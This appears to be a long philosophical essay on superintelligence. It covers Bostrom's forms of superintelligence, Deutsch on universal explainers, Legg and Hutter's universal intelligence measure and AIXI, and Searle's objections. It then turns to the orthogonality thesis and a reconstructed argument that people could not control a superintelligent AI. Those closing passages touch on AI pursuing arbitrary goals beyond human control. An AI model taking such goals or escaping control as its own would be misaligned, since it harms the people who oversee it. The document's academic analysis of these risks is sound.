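A single fast mind can replace a small group more easily than a large one. Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A group of 20,000 would put in 400 million hours. A single mind working nonstop would have to run about 46,000 times as fast as a person to fit those hours into a year. It would also have to learn the specialised knowledge of all 20,000 experts, which may be more than a human-sized memory can hold.

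Replacing quality is harder. Bostrom asks whether an office building full of hacks could write something as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. The answer depends on two things: whether any of them has a chance of writing it, and whether the others would notice. If each of N thinkers independently has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one does is:

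P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each thinker has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a million thinkers have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it, and ten million are almost certain to succeed. If each thinker's chance is zero, no number of thinkers is enough. MegaEarth does well partly because its inhabitants vary, so a larger population has more exceptionally able people. A million copies of one average mind would lack this variation, and if the original could never have solved the problem, the copies might not either.

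Others can easily recognize a correct mathematical proof because they can check it line by line. This is harder with a novel or a new scientific framework, where no part makes sense until the rest is in place. Bostrom similarly describes the problems that defeat a loose collective as having parts so interdependent that nobody can check a partial solution.

This also gives some reason to doubt his claim about indirect reach. A crowd of ordinary thinkers could get round a problem that is too hard for them by building a better mind, but only if they can build one. Perhaps they can. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms have become more efficient mostly through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, and a crowd can make small improvements. But inventing a better kind of mind is a different task from making a known kind of system train more efficiently, so this is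 only modest support for Bostrom.

In *Researcher returns diminish*, the economist Robin Hanson reports a calculation that ignores all these differences. It replaces the thousand average researchers of the past with a million emulated AI researchers, each a hundred times better than average and a million times faster than a human. Multiplying the three advantages gives progress a hundred billion times faster. This treats a hundredfold gain in quality as equivalent to a hundredfold gain in numbers, and assumes that doubling research effort always doubles progress. Hanson objects to the second assumption because, as his title says, he thinks the returns from adding researchers diminish.

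### Thoughts no human could have

A quality superintelligence might only be much better at finding ideas that people could understand once they heard them. A stronger claim is that it could have thoughts no human could ever have. The usual argument for this starts from animals. A dog can't understand what an electron is, however patiently someone explains it. Human brains also evolved and have their own limits, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the first species able to do physics could also understand everything.

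The philosopher Colin McGinn calls such a limit "cognitive closure". A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that humans can't form the concept of that property, which is why consciousness continues to baffle them. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so a mind that formed concepts differently might find the answer easy.

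It is hard to know whether anything is closed to human understanding. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, adds that people may be unable even to frame some questions properly, without noticing. Like a child who asks when dreaming becomes waking, they would think they were more or less on the right track. Nobody can therefore give a clear example of a question that humans can't frame. This makes the claim hard to refute, and it also means that long failure on a problem is weak evidence for closure. People failed to explain heredity for thousands of years before they succeeded.

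The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the idea that a superintelligence could understand things humans never could. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that brains, like ordinary computers, can run any program if they have enough time and memory. Human hardware is therefore limited only in speed and memory, he says, and people can extend both with computers, as they used to with pencil and paper. Any further obstacle that extra hardware couldn't remove would make part of the world inexplicable, and Deutsch considers believing in that no better than believing in the supernatural. In his view, humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything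 that anyone can. An artificial general intelligence would be one too, so it could understand the same things as a human.

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Dogs can't understand electrons, yet electrons aren't supernatural, so a property that humans can't understand need not be supernatural either. Deutsch can answer that humans are universal explainers and dogs are not, but that is the point in dispute. He is fairly open about this, and says he is guessing that an AI would be a general-purpose explainer.

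In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers the possibility that some concepts need specialised hardware that humans lack. He replies that any such hardware is just a computer connected to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could do the same job for anyone without it. This defends the universality of humans who can add parts to their brains, but doesn't show that people as they are now could have every thought. When Bostrom describes problems beyond any human collective, he means humans without enhancement, so to that extent he and Deutsch could both be right.

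Patel also mentions that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, because they lack software, meaning knowledge and culture, rather than hardware. He adds that someone could in principle program an ape with a full human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes have good enough hardware but still do no physics, so software accounts for the difference between apes and people. Universal hardware then gives no reason to think that human software is the best possible.

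### What universality does and does not show

A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and most computer scientists believe that it can compute anything that any other machine can. A computer is universal if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. A patient person with unlimited scrap paper could follow a Turing machine's rules by hand, so if this belief is right, no superintelligence could compute something that a human with paper couldn't compute in principle. In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a thread from the same reading group, one participant asks whether quality superintelligence is therefore just speed superintelligence.

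Nobody has unlimited time to work through a computation step by step. Someone who performed one step per second for 2,000 hours a year would complete 288 million steps in a forty-year career. A two-gigahertz processor would finish them in about a seventh of a second. Bostrom's 1998 paper gave a higher estimate for the brain of 10^17 operations a second. A person doing one operation per second would need about three billion years to work through one second of brain activity at that rate.

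A person could also finish such a calculation without understanding it. Bostrom points out that someone with an IQ of 85, and perhaps a gifted chimpanzee, could learn to operate a Turing machine, but neither would be likely to come up with general relativity. A commenter on the Deutsch post says a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic correctly without knowing what they were for. If the child forgot a rule, he couldn't work it out again. Understanding an idea involves being able to use it, connect it to others and reconstruct it, and the ability to follow steps provides none of this.

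Deutsch doesn't confuse the two, since he makes a separate claim about explanation, but the mathematics of Turing machines doesn't make that claim certain. It depends on whether every true explanation can be divided into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind. Bostrom notes that people can hold only four or five items in working memory at once, and have trouble learning a category whose defining rule combines just three or four conditions. But people are good at packing many ideas into one, as physicists do with the word "field". This has worked well enough that undergraduates now learn many ideas that once needed a genius. It may always work, but that humans understand every explanation they have found is weak evidence for this, because they would not have found the ones they couldn't understand.

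### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. They don't sort these advantages by Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but doing so shows that the advantages support some forms much more than others.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form that it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
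| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More steps of thought in a given time, one after another or in parallel | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind at once, and remembering much of the internet | Quality, possibly |
| Independence from any one computer | Moving to better hardware, perhaps while running | Speed |
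| Exact copying | Duplicating a trained system together with everything it has learned | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Letting many copies learn from what happens to each | Collective |

The case that a digital mind could think faster than a human is strong but easy to overstate. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because the brain does a vast number of things at once and a digital mind would have to do them too.

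AI systems can be copied and can share what they learn, which removes two of the main constraints on human organisations. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait more than a decade for someone to train, whereas a trained program can be running on a second computer within minutes. People also have to put what they know into words before others can learn it, while identical AI systems can instead average the changes that learning makes to each of them. Genewein and colleagues caution, however, that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them.

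Of the advantages on this list, only memory clearly bears on quality. A mind that could keep a thousand conditions in view might grasp relationships that people have to work out piece by piece. But Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people may benefit from taking in and giving out information slowly, because this forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine with fast connections may not need such models, so it may never develop them, or may develop very different ones. Its thinking could then differ in kind from human thinking without being better. The list therefore makes a good case for faster and more numerous machines, but a much weaker one for machines with thoughts that people can't have.

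### Better equipment or better intelligence

One recent objection to the word "superintelligence" is that speed, memory and copying are equipment, so a machine that has them is only "super-equipped", just as a dragster is faster than a bicycle but still travels on wheels. In one version of the objection, any system has exactly eight ways to resolve conflicting demands with limited resources, and more computing power lets a mind use them faster but can't add a ninth. Another argument for the objection is that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so if a machine produced something that it couldn't explain to people even in principle, there would be no reason to call the result intelligent.

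People who make this objection can still think such machines are dangerous. A system with ordinary faults that controlled a power grid at electronic speed could do enormous damage before anyone noticed.

The obvious reply is that a large enough difference in degree matters as much in practice as a difference in kind. Bostrom's definition is about performance, so a machine that meets it is a superintelligence, however it does so. A builder who needs to lift a steel beam will hire a crane, even though cranes lift in much the same way as arms do.

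The argument from explanation depends heavily on the words "enough time". If an explanation would take five hundred years to follow, no human will ever understand it. People can also have good reason to trust a result they don't understand. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof even if no mathematician can follow it. Defenders of the ninth way of thinking can't describe it, but if McGinn is right about closure, we would expect that whether or not it exists.

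The objection does succeed against anyone who moves from "far better than us" to "beyond our understanding" without a further argument. If machines' only advantages are speed, memory and numbers, people could in principle review all of their work afterwards and understand it, but this would take many people. A single emulation running nonstop at 10,000 times human speed would do 120 years of work a day. Even if checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, twelve people would need a year to check each day's output.

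## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Calling a machine more intelligent than people seems to assume that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, as people can be ranked by height. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this assumption the linear model and argue against it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). In the linear model, chess programs rank below people because they can do only one thing, AGI is about level with people, and superintelligence is far above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes a machine that reaches the human baseline, later matches all of humanity combined, and eventually far surpasses it.

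The linear model isn't about speed, but claims about speed often rely on it. Anyone who draws an intelligence explosion as a rising curve, with time along the bottom, needs a quantity to put up the side. (The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this by arguing from particular abilities, without a general notion of intelligence.)

### Shifting, vague and unprincipled

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make three objections to using "human-level intelligence" as a mark on the scale. The weakest is that the mark keeps shifting. People once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, but stopped once machines mastered it. If people believed that only a generally intelligent being could play chess well, they were right to drop chess as a test when a program with no other abilities played it well.

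The mark is also vague because it depends on how general intelligence is scored. To score a system, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, measure the system's performance at each and combine the results. They could add a rule that a bad enough failure at an important task lowers the whole score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine that such a procedure, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

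Critics also object that humans are an arguably unprincipled choice of standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at some human skills, such as spelling. Humans learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and they can't sense electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI*, gives another example. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

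This matters a great deal for a theory of intelligence in general, but less for the claim that machines could surpass people, which deliberately uses humans as the standard. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because "surpass" also seems to require combining different abilities into one overall measure.

If a single capacity lay behind performance in every domain, we could measure that capacity and wouldn't need to choose weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Picking out objects in a cluttered room and solving a word puzzle both take very complex processing, but it isn't clear that they use the same capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a set of more specific intellectual abilities rather than one all-purpose mechanism.

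### What test scores show about people

The best evidence for a single capacity comes from human test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a person's scores on many different tests to estimate one number, the g-factor (*g* for "general intelligence"), which reflects what the scores have in common. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), explains that g is compatible with separate abilities. Many psychologists picture a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it, so someone can have a high g and also an especially good musical sense.

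The g-factor describes how people differ from one another. It is a little like the link between arm and leg length. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so a tailor can guess one measurement from the other. This works because human bodies grow in much the same way. It wouldn't work for robots, whose builders could choose the length of each limb separately. Similarly, an AI system's ability at one task may not predict its ability at another the way it does in people.

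Intelligence tests have the same limitation. Legg and Hutter point out that the tests rely on the person taking them being more than a collection of specialised procedures for answering common test questions. This is obviously true of humans, but a programmer could build such a collection, and it might earn a respectable IQ while being almost useless at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, which plainly doesn't establish that they are human-level AGI.

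Chollet is also cautious because test designers include only tasks that humans can do, since a question nobody could answer wouldn't show how people differ. They then check whether the test predicts success at things people value, such as school. So even a perfect measure of g would cover only a human selection of tasks.

Researchers could run the same statistics on many AI systems and might well find a common factor, because more training often makes a system better at many things at once. But this factor would describe how those particular systems differ. It wouldn't have to match the human one, and a system of a new design might not fit it.

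### Savant systems

If machine abilities need not rise together, a machine could be far above people in some domains and far below them in others. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such machines "savant systems" and counts today's chatbots among them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who take up her idea, note that the name refers to savant syndrome, a term many autistic people object to. Schneider groups savant systems and superintelligences together as "hyperintelligence", but a superintelligence would have no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans, while a savant system has such deficits along with at least one superhuman skill.

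Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, and argues that superintelligence could arrive without strict AGI coming first. A chatbot that writes faster and knows more than any person would have to be "dumbed down" to qualify as strict AGI, even if its makers removed all its weaknesses. Anyone who expects a machine that acts just like a person to come first might therefore be surprised by superintelligence.

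This argument is compatible with the linear model. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, every climber who reaches a summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but not by the same path. A machine could likewise match humans overall with a very different mixture of strengths and weaknesses. They go further themselves, and think there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. In their view, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and this capacity varies separately for each of a vast number of goals and environments.

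On this view, one ridiculous mistake reveals little about a machine's other abilities. Researchers can make image-recognition software misidentify a photograph by changing it in ways too small for people to see. Critics have taken these errors as proof that the software understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. They also cite 2019 experiments that found the software was responding consistently to image features people can't see.

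The comparison is a fair defence of a machine's general ability, but it gives less support to the claim that the machine is a superintelligence. If a system can identify tumours better than any doctor but misses an obvious one whenever the scanner adds a little noise, it has a weakness in a domain that matters, however good it is at everything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savant systems are much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines differ from people in design. That difference is a good reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect some of them to stay below the human level, since a machine could outperform every person even at its weakest task.

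### Comparing abilities without adding them up

An ability profile lists a system's level of performance in each domain without combining the levels into one score. Suppose there are only three domains, say mathematics, programming and persuasion, and that a human scores 5 in each. System A scores 9, 9 and 3, and system B scores 6 in each. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Mathematics | Programming | Persuasion | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 |
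|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The ranking depends on how much weight persuasion gets, and the scores don't determine that weight. With equal weights, A comes first and the human last, but if persuasion has a weight of 0.8, A comes last. In general, A's average is 9 − 6w, where w is the weight of persuasion, so A falls below B when w is more than 1/2 and below the human when w is more than 2/3.

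Even if every domain gets equal weight, the way the list is divided determines how much each ability counts. Suppose that one researcher treats persuasion as a single domain and another divides it into eight, such as sales, diplomacy and courtroom argument, with A scoring 3 in each. The second researcher now has ten domains, so mathematics and programming count for a tenth each and persuasion for eight tenths, and A's average is 4.2 again.

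System B beats the human in all three domains, so its average is higher under every weighting. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. By this definition, B dominates the human but A doesn't. If one system falls behind another in any domain, a weighting that puts enough emphasis on that domain will rank the first system lower overall.

Price indexes work the same way. Statisticians measure inflation by choosing a basket of goods and tracking its price. When some prices rise and others fall, one basket can show inflation while another doesn't, but if every price rises, every basket shows inflation. The choice of basket is somewhat arbitrary, but that doesn't mean prices can't rise.

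Dominance doesn't require a common unit. Multiplying all the mathematics scores by a hundred would change the averages, but B would still dominate the human. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Neither A nor the human dominates the other, so we can say only that each is better at some things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument requires no more than this, and it leaves open the possibility of a machine that is better than people at everything on the list.

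Bostrom's definition requires more than dominance, because a superintelligence must "greatly" exceed humans. B scores 6 against 5, but if the scores only rank performances, the one-point gap might be tiny or enormous. Applying "greatly" requires a way to measure the size of the gap. Chess has one, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to rate AI systems through similar pairwise contests on many tasks. Its designers acknowledged that they had not worked out which tasks to include or how important each was.

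A definition could specify how far a machine must surpass humans without using a single scale. For example, it could require the machine to win 99 games of chess out of 100 against the world champion, make a tenth as many wrong diagnoses as the best physician and prove theorems in a hundredth of the time. These thresholds are in different units, but they don't need to be converted into a common one. People would still have to agree on a threshold for each domain, but this is easier than agreeing on how much chess is worth compared with medicine.

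The words "virtually all" make weights necessary again. A system with scores of 50, 50 and 4 is far better than the human at mathematics and programming but slightly worse at persuasion, so it doesn't dominate. Whether it surpasses people in "virtually all" domains depends on how much persuasion matters. But people now only have to agree on whether a few exceptions matter, which they might easily do even if they would never agree on a complete set of weights.

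### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to find a principled way to choose the weights. They informally define intelligence by saying that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions.

Counting every possible problem equally doesn't work. A result called the "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on others, so a genius would tie with someone who guessed. Legg and Hutter escape this result by giving some environments more weight than others. They call the resulting measure universal intelligence:

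Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It may be a program, or a person pressing keys. All that matters is which action it chooses after each history of actions and results.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal, such as winning a game.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including random ones, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1.
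- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards after multiplying each by the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, and a guess of none or two is right a quarter of the time. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1. An agent that always guesses one head has a V of 0.5, and one that always guesses none has a V of 0.25. If the coins were biased, a good agent would notice and change its guess.

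The limit on total reward also determines how much early success counts relative to later success. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. They are equal after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how long the game is assumed to last. In the formula, this assumption is built into each environment, because its rewards must shrink or stop at some point.

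The weight 2^(−K) halves with every additional bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, gives the same four numbers but then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward using Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers the measure a conscientious effort but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for it.

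The measure ranks some simple agents as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low, and one that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores below the agent with the table, because chess is only one environment and its fairly long description gives it a small weight.

Nobody knows where people would rank on this measure. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and wonder whether a person's universal intelligence is very high compared with that of some machine learning programs. *Human ≠ AGI* goes further, claiming that an agent combining the abilities of the AI programs of 2020, such as translation and game-playing, would on average outperform any person across all possible problems. Deep Blue's low score is a reason to doubt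 this. Combining a thousand specialised programs adds a thousand small weights to the score, but the formula mostly rewards learning in simple environments that the agent has never seen.

The emphasis on simple environments is open to objection. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, which is about the information in twelve typed characters, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An environment as detailed as a hospital would need a far longer description, so it would count for almost nothing. A partial reply is that simple environments can still be difficult. The rules of Go are short, yet people spend their lives learning to play it well. Even so, a measure that gives almost no weight to environments like hospitals is poorly suited to judging whether a machine surpasses people in the domains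 they care about.

### The agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, a mathematical construction that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in. It first gives each environment the probability weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it updates these probabilities, lowering those of environments that don't fit what it observed. It then considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It explores when it expects the information to increase its later reward, so it needs no separate instruction to be curious.

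AIXI has the highest average score across environments, but it doesn't win in every one. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Whoever answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player will say "Yes" again, but the man shoots anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A player who wasn't bright enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. An agent that reasons perfectly from its evidence can therefore do worse than a less intelligent one in a particular environment. Genewein and colleagues add that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a given set of tests, though AIXI would overtake it as the tests became broader.

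No computer can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because K is uncomputable. To show that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining which will eventually stop. AIXI needs the same weights, so no computer can run it either. Even if someone supplied K for every environment, considering every possible future in all of them would be far too slow to be practical.

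Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Testers could estimate the score by generating random programs that describe environments, trying the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. They could also replace K with a computable measure that accounts for running time. An earlier test, the C-Test, does this for letter puzzles. For example, it gives the sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", a complexity of 9. People have taken the C-Test with reasonable results, but it measures only the ability to spot patterns, not to act. Genewein and colleagues report that existing programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

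### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A program that describes chess can be a few characters long in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take several pages in another. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore defined relative to a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. Switching to another reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. A few extra bits hardly matter when the description is millions of bits long. They matter more in the formula for universal intelligence, because each extra bit halves a description's weight and short descriptions have most of the weight.

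Suppose that there are only two environments. Agent X expects rewards of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and agent Y expects 0.5 and 1.0. On one reference machine the environments have complexities of 2 and 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32:

X: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.228

Y: 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.156

On another machine the complexities are the other way round:

X: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.053

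Y: 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/4 = 0.266

X scores higher than Y on the first machine, but Y has five times X's score on the second. The agents are the same, and no complexity has changed by more than three bits. The order can reverse because, as with system A and the human, neither agent dominates the other.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the test uses a different reference machine from AIXI's. They also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

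One of their constructions uses an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the one AIXI chooses, and gives every other agent full reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

The same trick can ruin AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" starting belief that any departure from a fixed routine probably leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI with this belief follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it. If the routine is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI is right a third of the time, while coin tosses would be right half the time. A system that only makes predictions sees the right answer whatever it predicts, so it recovers from bad starting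 beliefs after a limited number of mistakes. AIXI may never recover, because it never tries the action that would prove it wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no theorem can show AIXI's performance to be independent of the machine, although such a theorem exists for prediction.

Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural. A natural one might behave better, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The mathematician Markus Müller looked for a set of weights over machines that would depend only on how easily they imitate one another, and proved that none exists. Another suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short program and that the ordinary machine can imitate with a short program. This requires someone to choose the ordinary machine, and it may not exclude much. A dogmatic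 machine on which AIXI abandons its routine only when it expects a reward below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the original machine. Imitation in the other direction needs a longer program if the routine is complicated, but the program can be short if the routine is to do nothing.

In a 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, defend a more modest use of the measure. Researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, since any universal computer can imitate any other using a program of fixed length, but the report concedes that the choice may matter in practice. It suggests gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, so that its predictions reflect the world rather than an arbitrary machine. Genewein and colleagues also say that they don't use the score literally. They use it as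 a continuum with AGI somewhere on it and ASI well above, and they don't need to know exactly where either one is.

This is a reasonable way to use the measure, but it loses most of what would have answered Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Using data from "interesting sources" means choosing weights that favour environments that interest people. Genewein and colleagues describe using different reference machines as a softer way of restricting the environments to relevant ones. The formula makes the choice of weights explicit, so people who disagree can see what they disagree about, but it doesn't show that one choice is correct.

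One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment. A dominant agent would never score lower, whatever the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other when all computable environments count. For any two agents that act differently in some situation, there is a computable environment that leads to that situation, then gives rewards forever after one agent's action and none after the other's. For example, a child who can't add may outscore the best mathematician on a quiz that gives points only for answering "five" to "What is two plus two?"

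So no machine could surpass people at every computable task. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by counting only domains "of interest". People have no use for a quiz that rewards wrong sums, so a machine could lose at it and still far outperform every human in mathematics, medicine and everything else that people want done well.

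## What superior ability does not imply: experience, goals and power

The superintelligence thesis leaves open what a superintelligent machine would experience, what it would aim at and how much power it would have. Such a machine could outperform every human at mathematics, medicine and everything else people want done well, and still feel nothing. It could devote all that ability to a goal people find absurd. It would also be unable to do some things, however well it reasoned.

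### Experience

Bostrom's 2014 definition, like his 1998 one, leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his explanation that his book is about the causes and consequences of superintelligence, not the metaphysics of mind. He grants that experience might matter greatly for some moral questions. In an endnote he says that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning that its internal states could really be about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris, but he considers this irrelevant to his book.

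The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed the book in 2014, thought it was very relevant. Searle is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who speaks no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following detailed English instructions. People outside the room think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of the messages. Searle holds that computers are in the same position.

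In the review he relied on a different argument. Some things, such as mountains and molecules, exist whatever anyone thinks, while others, such as money and marriage, depend on people's attitudes. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), in The Hedgehog Review, explains that Searle puts machine computation in the second group. When a person adds 2 and 2, she really is calculating. In a pocket calculator, electrical states change, and this counts as addition only because a conscious being can read the states as numbers. The philosopher Preston reconstructs the underlying argument, which goes roughly like this:

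1. To compute is to handle symbols according to rules about their form.
2. Physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. Someone has to treat it as one.
3. So physics alone doesn't make anything a computer.
4. What a thought is about doesn't depend on an observer.
5. So computing can't be enough to give a machine thoughts.

This goes further than Searle's Chinese room argument, in which he accepted that the computer handles symbols. He concluded that superintelligent computers would literally have no intelligence, motivation or agency, and that their rising up by themselves to kill us "is not a real danger".

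The second step is open to question. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle discussed in the same review, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that many things depend on both an object and whoever uses it. Whether something is food depends on the eater, but sand is never food for people. People decide that certain marks stand for numbers, but they can't turn a brick into a useful calculator by deciding to read it as one, because a calculator's circuits have to change in the right way.

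Even if Searle is right about all five steps, they don't rule out a machine that performs at a superintelligent level. In the thread *Searle vs Bostrom*, started by Forumite (2022), a commenter quotes a reply Chalmers had already given to such objections. For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. He says systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) asks more bluntly who would care what we called such a machine once it was arguing the point with us.

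Searle anticipated this reply and agreed that behaviour is enough if we only want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess. But he argued that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must think its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answers that the danger lies in what the machine does. Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe because they could hurt people, not because they might be malicious. Searle himself found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, and those robots would be just as deadly without any desires of their own. The only question left is whether a program could do such harm without anyone intending it, and ordinary software often does things its programmers didn't intend.

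Searle also compared brains with hearts. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, because it duplicates what a real heart does. He thought an artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate whatever in the brain causes consciousness, though perhaps in a completely different material. This is a reasonable point about consciousness, but it doesn't apply to most intellectual work. A simulated mathematician could produce a real proof, because a proof is made of symbols. So someone who agrees with Searle might object to the word "intellect" in Bostrom's definition, but could replace it with "machine" and accept the rest.

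### Any goal with any intelligence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards a final one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. His examples include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The "almost" allows for exceptions such as the goal of being stupid.

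The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile goals are likely. The criticism is fair against anyone who does that, because we cannot infer how often engineers would build a paperclip maximiser by accident from the fact that one could exist.

Müller and Cannon have a different objection. They reconstruct the standard argument for danger as follows:

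- Premise 1: People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
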